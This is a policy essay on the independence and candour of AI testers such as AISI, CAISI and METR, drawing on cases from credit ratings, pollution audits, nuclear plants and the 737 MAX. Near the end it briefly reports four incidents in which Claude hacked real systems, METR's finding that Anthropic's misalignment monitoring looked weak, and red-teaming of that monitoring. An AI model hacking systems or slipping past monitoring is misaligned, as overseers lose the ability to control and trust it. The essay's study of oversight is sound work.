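AISI and CAISI jointly tested two American models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before their release in late 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the o1 tests as "separate but complementary". The American team used 40 public hacking challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model solved 35%. The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and reported that at one level of difficulty o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%.

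So o1 looked better at hacking than existing models in the American tests and worse in the British ones. Both results could be right, because the teams set different tasks. The British result is also uncertain, because the full technical report gives 46% for both models (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). A developer that wanted to play down o1's hacking skills could have quoted only the British figure, but it would have gained little because the institutes published both figures together. However, the British institute withheld its findings on biology.

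The international network's first joint exercise shows that testers can get different results from the same questions. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. On school mathematics problems, Singapore first recorded a score of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the teams traced the gap to how their software read the answers and how much text they let the model write. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

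On a reading test, the UK team measured the model's score at 73.3%, the Singapore team at 77.5% and the US team at 82.7%. The US team had put more work into its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. If the test had measured a dangerous skill and the threshold for concern had been 80%, only the US team would have reported a danger. A developer choosing a tester to get a favorable result would therefore prefer one that puts little effort into drawing out a model's best performance, and that tester might be honest.

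The choice of test can affect results even more. In the third exercise, in July 2025, AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute ran two sets of hacking challenges on two open-weight models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model solved about 68% of the tasks in one set and 11% in the other, and the second model solved about 57% and 8%. Changing the instructions or removing one of the models' tools had no significant effect.

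The institutes already share testing tools. In that exercise, they ran one set of challenges with software that CAISI had built, although the US didn't take part, and analysed the results with a statistical tool from AISI. CAISI had also used Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, in its hacking tests of o1.

In another part of the exercise, led by Singapore, two AI models judged whether agents had behaved safely. They disagreed with human reviewers 23% and 28% of the time and were more lenient than the humans in most languages, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. If all the institutes relied on the same automated judge, they would all be too lenient about the same things.

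The network's ten members are far from being ten separate checks. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded what each institute did in the three published exercises, which ran from November 2024 to July 2025, and found no later one. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could have spotted the judges' mistakes in Kiswahili, but they didn't control the scoring.

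These exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods. The third didn't name the models, so developers couldn't advertise the results and customers couldn't use them to choose a product.

### Credit ratings and medical devices

Companies that sell bonds usually pay an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to rate how likely they are to repay. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, showed in theory that this can mislead investors even if every agency is honest, because the seller can collect several ratings and publish only the best. The seller gains little from this when the bond is simple, because the agencies nearly agree, but their estimates of a complicated bond differ more, and the best of them is likely to be too high. More agencies make the problem worse, as in the example with ten testers. The model assumes that investors don't allow for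 the ratings they never see.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, also considered agencies that can inflate their ratings to win business. They found that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than one, because the seller has more chances to shop for a good rating. Inflation is more likely when many investors take ratings at face value, and in booms, when an agency's reputation is less at risk.

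Both papers are theoretical, and the evidence from real markets is mixed. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share in corporate bonds, the established agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that among top-rated slices of collateralised debt obligations, which are complicated bundles of loans, those rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one. The agencies seem to have loosened their standards when a competitor was more generous. If sellers had simply been hiding bad ratings, the slices with one rating should have done worse.

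This second problem may be more serious for AI testers, because they too compete for developers' cooperation. In the original example of the participation condition, the benefit of being tested was 4 and the developer accepted candour of up to 0.5. Suppose CAISI has already found half the faults and supplied half the reassurance, so AISI adds a benefit of only 2. The most candour the developer will accept from AISI then falls to 0.17. One tester can therefore make another easier to refuse, even if the developer never hides a result.

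Medical devices in Europe are a closer match in one way, because the assessors examine a product's safety. Before most higher-risk devices can be sold in the EU, a private company called a notified body has to certify them. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant, with a design based on one already withdrawn for safety reasons. Cohen (2012), in *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation*, reported that the reporters found notified bodies willing to approve it. This showed that a determined manufacturer could find a lax assessor, but not how many real manufacturers did.

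The EU's 2017 medical device regulation is meant to make this harder. A manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and when it applies to a new body, it has to declare any earlier refusal or withdrawal. If it withdraws before a decision, the body has to tell the others. The manufacturer can still start with whichever body it expects to be easiest.

AI developers have less to gain from shopping among testers than bond sellers or device makers do, because they can generally launch a model without a pass from AISI or CAISI. They would have more to gain if governments, insurers or large customers began to require a good result from any one recognised tester.

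### Has any AI developer been shown to shop?

No AI developer is publicly known to have chosen a government tester because it expected a more lenient assessment, or to have dropped one after a bad result and taken the same model to another. OpenAI and Anthropic have each worked with AISI and CAISI at the same time, whereas a developer seeking leniency would choose only the more lenient tester. But a developer that did this successfully would leave little public evidence of it.

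The closest example of a developer choosing between government testers is Anthropic's decision in September 2026 to give Mythos 5.1 to American testers but not to AISI, though that restriction probably came from the US government. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the US administration was already dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

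That is a government steering access towards its own testers, however strict they are, whereas a developer that shops avoids strict testers in any country. The public loses an independent check either way, but rules for developers can't do much about steering, because the developer doesn't make the decision.

Outsiders can also find it hard to tell the two apart. A developer that would rather avoid AISI could accept a government request without resisting, or interpret it more broadly than the government intended. A government that wants its own companies to do well might prefer the tester it controls.

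### What would make shopping harder?

The most direct remedy is to extend the list of tested models suggested earlier into a register that all the testers share. For each model, it would also show which testers the developer approached, which version each one received, and whether the test was finished, abandoned or refused. Recording abandoned tests matters because a developer might otherwise pull out if early results looked bad.

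A reader who saw one published pass and two finished tests with no result would then have good reason to be suspicious. If both missing results were failures, the risk would be 86%. The register would also increase what a developer loses by refusing. In the example where AISI adds a benefit of only 2, raising that loss from 1 to 3 would bring the acceptable candour from 0.17 back up to 0.5.

The main difficulty is getting CAISI to join. It has reportedly been ordered not to publish findings, which might stop it from contributing even a list of names. AISI could start alone, but a British register would show only that AISI hadn't received a model, and outsiders wouldn't know whether anyone else had.

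It would be less demanding for everyone if testers privately told each other when they received a model, much as Europe's notified bodies have to tell each other when a manufacturer withdraws. This would stop a developer from telling each institute that the other had already checked the model. It wouldn't help customers, who would never see the notices. The developers' agreements may also limit what the institutes can tell each other.

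If AISI learns before finishing its own tests that CAISI has found nothing, it may look less hard, and the two will start to make the same mistakes. It would be better for testers to tell each other about a submission at once but share results only after each has written down its own conclusions, unless a fault puts people in immediate danger.

Developers would gain less from choosing a lenient tester if all testers ran the same minimum tests. The network's first guidance on good practice, finished in 2026, covers how to choose tests, how to get the best performance out of a model and how to make results comparable, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance does not list tests that every model must face. Agreeing on such a list would be partly a political negotiation, since NIST has said that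 CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

The institutes would have to agree on the instructions, answer length and scoring for each test on a common list, because the pilot on Llama 3.1 showed that naming the same test isn't enough. If the list were too long, all the testers would have the same blind spots and developers would have a fixed target to train for. A short common core, with each institute adding its own private tests, seems the best compromise. AISI did a small version of this for o1, with 15 public and 32 private hacking challenges.

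The last remedy is to ban exclusive access, so a developer that gives one tester a model would have to offer it to the others on the same terms. If the ban covered all ten members of the network, developers would have to trust ten governments with their secrets and support ten sets of tests, and some might give early access to nobody. A rule covering just AISI and CAISI would be much less of a burden on the five developers, since most of them already deal with both.

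The smaller institutes could take part in tests that AISI or CAISI hosts, but only if they can do more than supply questions and translations. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants in joint tests get direct access to the model, lead at least one part of the work and have clear rights to publish. Otherwise, one or two governments may do the work behind a result that carries ten governments' names.

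None of this would stop a government from telling a developer to withhold a model from some testers. The developer could at least promise to tell those testers that a government had asked for this, unless the law forbids it. A tester left out without that notice would then have more reason to suspect that the developer was avoiding it.

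## What happened in other industries that relied on cooperation?

Cooperation has generally worked better in industries where a regulator with real powers backed it. The evidence ranges from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India to the crashes of two Boeing airliners. Most of it supports the critics of purely voluntary testing, but the Boeing case shows that legal powers achieve little if the regulator lets the company do too much of the examining itself.

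### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting kinds of factory in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the auditor no longer depends on the factory.

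The old system had safeguards on paper. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no auditor could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They randomly moved about half of the plants to a new system with four changes:

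- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A common fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about 10 days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

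Toward the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. The results for airborne particles show what the auditors had been doing. This table gives the share of readings that fell just inside the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

| System | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but rechecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from hiring better auditors.

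Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, although a few extreme readings account for up to half of that. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest reports probably affected the dirtiest plants most because the regulator was most likely to penalize them. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its power, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than 10 times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

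Auditors became much more honest under the new system, with no clear drop in the share of plants taking part. In the first year, 70% of plants in the new system submitted an audit, compared with 74% in the old one. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

But these audits were compulsory, and a plant that didn't submit one risked losing its water and electricity, so R in the participation condition was high. The trial shows that candid audits need not drive companies away when refusing has serious consequences, but it provides little evidence about what happens when refusing has almost none. Even with these penalties, about 30% of plants in Gujarat submitted no audit, and the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were staying out of the old system.

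Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers who did the rechecks might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

AISI and CAISI charge no fees, so for them the closest equivalent to the next audit contract is access to the developer's next model.

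### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but could decide how much.

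Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One board member described the association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the rules, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the association had never done so.

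King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for a facility's size and its branch of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme had done harm. But they found no sign that it had made members cleaner. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a chemical company could have reported large reductions even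 if the programme had contributed nothing.

The study covers only routine toxic emissions, and members may have reported theirs more carefully. The programme may have done better on other problems, since Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) later found that it reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. This fits the pattern in AI testing. An explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, so the owner has good reason to learn from other companies how to prevent one, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

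Responsible Care had plenty of cooperation, with membership among the companies in the study growing from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996. Poor performers had good reason to join, because it exposed nobody and they gained the most from looking respectable. The number of AI developers that have signed agreements with CAISI is therefore very weak evidence of how good the testing is.

The industry eventually responded to the criticism. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King reports in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks, along with either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government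 regulation to discipline members.

### When do companies keep their promises?

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used records from 1993 to 2003 on factories subject to the Clean Air Act to see which of the companies that had promised a regulator directly that they would police themselves went on to comply better.

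Factories were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Factories with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

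This complicates the argument that leverage destroys goodwill. Companies cooperated more sincerely when their whole industry was closely inspected, perhaps because those that behaved well could trust that their rivals weren't cheating. Companies that were threatened individually seem to have made promises only to escape the threat. This suggests that a government would do better to examine every major AI developer routinely than to threaten one of them after a scandal.

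Short and Toffel's evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial's because they didn't randomly choose which factories inspectors watched or which ones made promises. The companies also knew what the law required, whereas AI developers have mostly promised to cooperate with tests that have no agreed pass mark.

### Confidential reviews of nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry is the most encouraging case for people who favour cooperation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and share lessons. Around 1990, it evaluated each plant about once every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). INPO's standards went beyond the legal minimum, but it had no legal authority, and the public never saw its reports.

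INPO depended on the utilities for its money and for honest answers. Its officials told GAO that publishing its reports would make plant staff less open, push utilities to defend themselves, and encourage them to aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. Supporters of discretion at AISI could make nearly the same argument. But INPO wanted to keep its reports secret, and GAO didn't test its argument.

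The secrecy had an important exception for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants and can shut them down. The NRC had inspectors based at each plant, and by 1990 they had to read every INPO evaluation of their plant and check that the utility had told the NRC about any serious safety problem. They couldn't keep copies or base enforcement on an evaluation. The NRC also carried out its own inspections. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to give the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

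Utilities also had financial reasons to cooperate. The commentator Devanney points out that federal law makes nuclear operators effectively insure one another, so each pays if another has a disaster. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Although INPO membership was voluntary, utilities therefore had little practical choice but to join.

INPO seems to have been very candid in private. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, and the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls its reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. An INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million, so utilities benefit directly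 from much of its advice. The United States has had no comparable accident since Three Mile Island, but it is hard to separate INPO's contribution from the NRC's.

This arrangement left the public less informed. Over two years around 1990, the NRC published about 180 safety notices but decided about 12 times not to publish one because INPO had already warned the industry privately, so it withheld roughly one warning in 16 from the public. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had issued a similar warning. In 1982 the NRC had also cut one type of special inspection from 10 a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. Good work by a private examiner can make a government complacent, even if nobody has captured either of them.

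This problem may be returning. In April 2026 the NRC was planning to reduce its inspections, which Nieh justified partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But many of the companies now designing reactors are startups that have never built one. Of nine companies in a government programme to get new reactors running quickly, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, though INPO was in talks with others outside the programme. An adviser to the startup Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing what oversight the NRC would create. If newcomers wait for the NRC to settle its oversight before they join INPO, the NRC can't safely rely on INPO to replace its inspections.

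Officials have recognised this limit before. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

The inspector who reads the confidential report is the useful part of this arrangement for AISI. AISI can privately tell a developer that its safeguards are weak, but no British official has the power to hold back the AI model if the developer does nothing.

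### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, must approve every new type of airliner before it can enter service in the United States. But it has never had enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees used to report directly to the FAA. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, they reported to Boeing managers, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw a Boeing organisation of about 1,500 people.

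The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, relying on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

A US House committee published the final report of its investigation in September 2020. The report cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of the responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid some findings, because it had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots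 to train in a simulator.

Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. The officials who decided how much training pilots needed worked for the FAA, and they still missed the danger. Boeing had changed MCAS during development so that it could operate in many more situations, including at low speed, but these officials still had the earlier version in mind. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the officials about the change, although a jury later acquitted the only one tried. AISI faces a similar risk whenever it tests an early snapshot of a model that the developer later changes.

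The FAA and Boeing had a close relationship throughout, and candour declined. The FAA had all the legal power it needed, but it depended on Boeing for engineers and information, and some of its managers were reluctant to use that power. A British testing law could fail in the same way if AISI still needed a developer's staff to run its most important experiments and explain the results.

People study the MAX because it went wrong, but American airlines had very few fatal accidents in the 2010s, while the FAA was delegating all this work. Congress kept delegation, but in December 2020 it passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who acts on the agency's behalf and makes it illegal to interfere with their work. In February 2024 an expert panel found that, despite the law, Boeing's new arrangements still left room for retaliation against these employees, for example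 through decisions about pay.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

The Gujarat reforms worked partly because there were hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. The researchers could assign auditors at random, and no single plant mattered much to any auditor. CAISI works with only five developers, and if one left, CAISI might lose early access to the most capable model.

Peer pressure can be easier among a small number of companies, as it probably was at INPO. But the nuclear utilities mostly didn't compete for customers, and each expected to suffer if another had an accident. AI developers compete fiercely and might gain business from a rival's scandal, so they have less reason to police each other and more reason to keep useful lessons to themselves.

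Tests in the older industries also had clearer answers. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and the engineers who checked them measured it the same way. If their readings differed greatly and consistently, somebody was probably cheating. In AI, as the joint exercise on Llama 3.1 showed, a different score might only mean that the second team had written better instructions. If a government paid AI testers according to how closely they agreed, as Gujarat did with its auditors, the testers might copy each other's methods.

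AI also changes too quickly for some of these arrangements. An evaluation every 17 months suits a power station that will run for decades, but Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 came about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. King and Lenox needed ten years of emissions data to show that Responsible Care had no visible benefit, and nobody will have ten years of comparable results on AI models. A weak voluntary scheme could therefore take longer to detect in AI, even though its consequences might arrive sooner.

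The regulators in these cases had power over companies on their own territory. A factory in Gujarat can't easily move, and the state can cut off its electricity. AISI, by contrast, mostly examines American companies, and the American government has shown that it can interrupt AISI's access.

The 737 MAX case is somewhat encouraging because foreign regulators acted before the American one did. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. Britain and the EU's aviation regulator followed on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. The EU's regulator then did its own review and kept the MAX grounded until January 2021, two months after the FAA had cleared it. The foreign regulators controlled whether airlines could fly Boeing's aircraft in large markets that Boeing needed, even though they had no authority over how Boeing designed aircraft in the United States.

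## Which terms in an access agreement protect a tester's independence?

Unlike the EU's aviation regulator, which kept the 737 MAX off the market, a voluntary tester can't block a product, but it can negotiate the terms on which it tests. A good agreement settles contentious questions, such as whether to publish a damaging result, before there are any findings. An official who has to decide on publication in the week before a launch is under much more pressure than one who settled it with the developer a year earlier.

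### Weak and strong terms

The last column of the table uses the participation condition, B + R ≥ K + c × p × L. B is the benefit of testing, R is the disadvantage of refusing, K is the fixed burden of taking part, c is the tester's candour, p is the chance of a damaging finding, and L is the developer's loss if that finding becomes public.

| Term | Weak version | Strong version | What the strong version changes |
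|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and depth | "Early access" | A near-final model four weeks before launch, with safeguards on and off, plus relevant internal records | Raises K and p, and raises B if testers find more to repair |
| Choice of tests | The developer approves the plan | The tester chooses | Raises p |
| Draft review | The developer can veto the report | The developer has ten working days to point out errors and secrets, but no veto | Raises c, while protection for secrets keeps K down |
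| Time for repairs | No deadline, so the tester may wait forever | A fixed period, after which the tester publishes | Lowers L if the developer makes the repair |
| Refusals and redactions | Both stay private | The tester publishes a note of each | Raises R, and makes hidden findings more visible |
| Payment | The developer pays a fee | The developer pays nothing | Removes a motive for the tester to lower c |
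| Ending access | At any time, without a reason | Notice and public reasons, and the tester finishes any test under way | Raises R |

A tester can offer one term in exchange for another. In the original example, the developer accepted candour of up to 0.5. Suppose deeper access raises K from 2 to 3 and p from 0.3 to 0.4, while extra help with repairs raises B from 4 to 4.5. The limit on candour falls to 0.31. If the tester also allows time for repairs, and this halves L, the limit rises to 0.63, so the tester gets deeper access and can publish more than in the original example.

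An access agreement has to give testers enough time before launch to do their work. AISI's most intensive tests can take several weeks, so early access is of little use if the model arrives a few days before launch.

Deep access always carries some risk of leaks, which a tester can reduce through its own security. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Even so, METR (2026) reported in a security update that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses.

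A developer's right to remove secrets from a report can become a veto over its findings if the developer alone decides what counts as secret. The agreement could list the permitted grounds for redaction and appoint a referee to read the original and redacted reports and state publicly whether the redactions stayed within those grounds.

The period for repairs also needs care. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If an AI tester reported a fault two weeks before a launch and had to stay silent for 90 days, the public could use the faulty model for 76 days without a warning. The tester could instead announce at launch that it had reported a serious fault and was still waiting for a repair. It might never publish details that would help somebody make a pathogen.

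A ban on fees doesn't remove every financial tie. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses significant amounts of free tokens, the units by which companies bill for use of their models. Tokens don't pay salaries, so this is a weaker tie than a fee, but a developer could still withdraw them after an unfavorable report. A government tester could pay the normal price where there is one, and publish the value of anything it gets free.

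### What is known about AISI's and CAISI's agreements?

Neither institute is known to have released the full text of an access agreement. Announcements and press reports reveal some terms. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, for example, and companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests. The British government's memorandum with Google DeepMind is public, but it covers cooperation in general.

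The terms that matter most for independence remain secret, including how much notice developers must give, whether they can veto a test or a report, and whether they can end access without giving a reason.

Britain's AISI publicly disagreed with Anthropic in October 2026, which suggests that the company had no veto over AISI's conclusions or chose not to use one. In 2024 AISI withheld its biology findings on OpenAI's o1. That could have been OpenAI's decision, the government's, or caution about publishing dangerous information.

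Most of this secrecy seems unnecessary, since terms such as notice periods aren't trade secrets. The institutes could publish a standard agreement and keep each company's technical arrangements in a confidential annex. Developers would then know that their rivals hadn't negotiated softer terms, and parliamentary committees could check whether officials had given developers a veto.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

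METR publishes far more about its terms than either government institute does, so its work with Anthropic is the best available example of how such terms operate.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (goals or behaviour that Anthropic didn't intend) that it had failed to notice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them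 to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had weak rights in this review. Anthropic could veto it or redact any part of it, and the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. At the top of the review, METR told readers about Anthropic's veto power, the company's comments and the limited access.

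A veto can affect what people write even if it is never used, and nobody outside METR can know whether the reviewers left anything out. But the reviewers did publish a harsh judgement that Anthropic had the right to block.

### METR's November assessment

On 15 October Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR, which its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like". The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff got company hardware, office space and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

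On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it had to rely on records and on what Anthropic's staff told it.

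Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR also criticised Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR could not have caught this without the private report. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might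 already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore opens with a statement about the redactions and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

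They have to rely on it because the published evidence is inconclusive. METR's main benchmark analysis estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times, but other choices of method gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fitted the data about equally well. Redactions can be much less serious than this. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 left out some long extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an assurance checklist, but Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

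The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the full November report. Anthropic refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

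This is a reasonable compromise. A reader outside the company could check that Anthropic had removed competitive secrets rather than embarrassing facts, and neither would have to be published. If Anthropic doesn't trust politicians to keep the secrets, it could show the report to a few AISI officials, who already handle confidential information from developers. The officials wouldn't be ideal referees, because AISI helps to fund METR.

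### How candid was METR?

METR's record is fairly good evidence that a tester without legal powers can be candid. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic widened METR's access later that year. METR (2026) published its original review, an updated one that accounted for planned changes to Anthropic's report, and a list of the differences. Government testers could do the same, so that readers could see any changes made to a report because of a developer's comments.

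Anthropic also benefited from the relationship. Its own search of about 141,000 records had missed one of the four incidents in which Claude hacked real systems, and Anthropic found that incident only while gathering material for METR.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but cut nothing from it. The November assessment lost most of its best evidence to redaction, even though METR had negotiated for more openness. The most likely explanation is that METR had seen many more secrets by November. Deeper access gives a developer more to redact, so a tester that gets it without strong terms on redaction may learn a great deal but be able to show the public very little of it.

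Anthropic may also be unusually willing to accept criticism, but Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to such terms too. All four took part in a pilot that METR reported on in May 2026. METR gave each company a private report. The company could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over what METR wrote.

### Should the same people help developers and judge them?

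AISI's testers met OpenAI's staff roughly once a week in 2025 to improve safeguards against biological misuse. Anyone who had spent months on that work might find it hard to call those safeguards inadequate. AISI could avoid this by having one team help a developer and another team, under a different manager, judge its models, and by barring staff from switching between the two teams for the same developer.

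METR has done both kinds of work for Anthropic. According to METR's *Updates*, a staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the company's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reviewed a risk report that relied partly on monitoring. The reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than it looked, so the earlier work evidently hadn't made them lenient about it.

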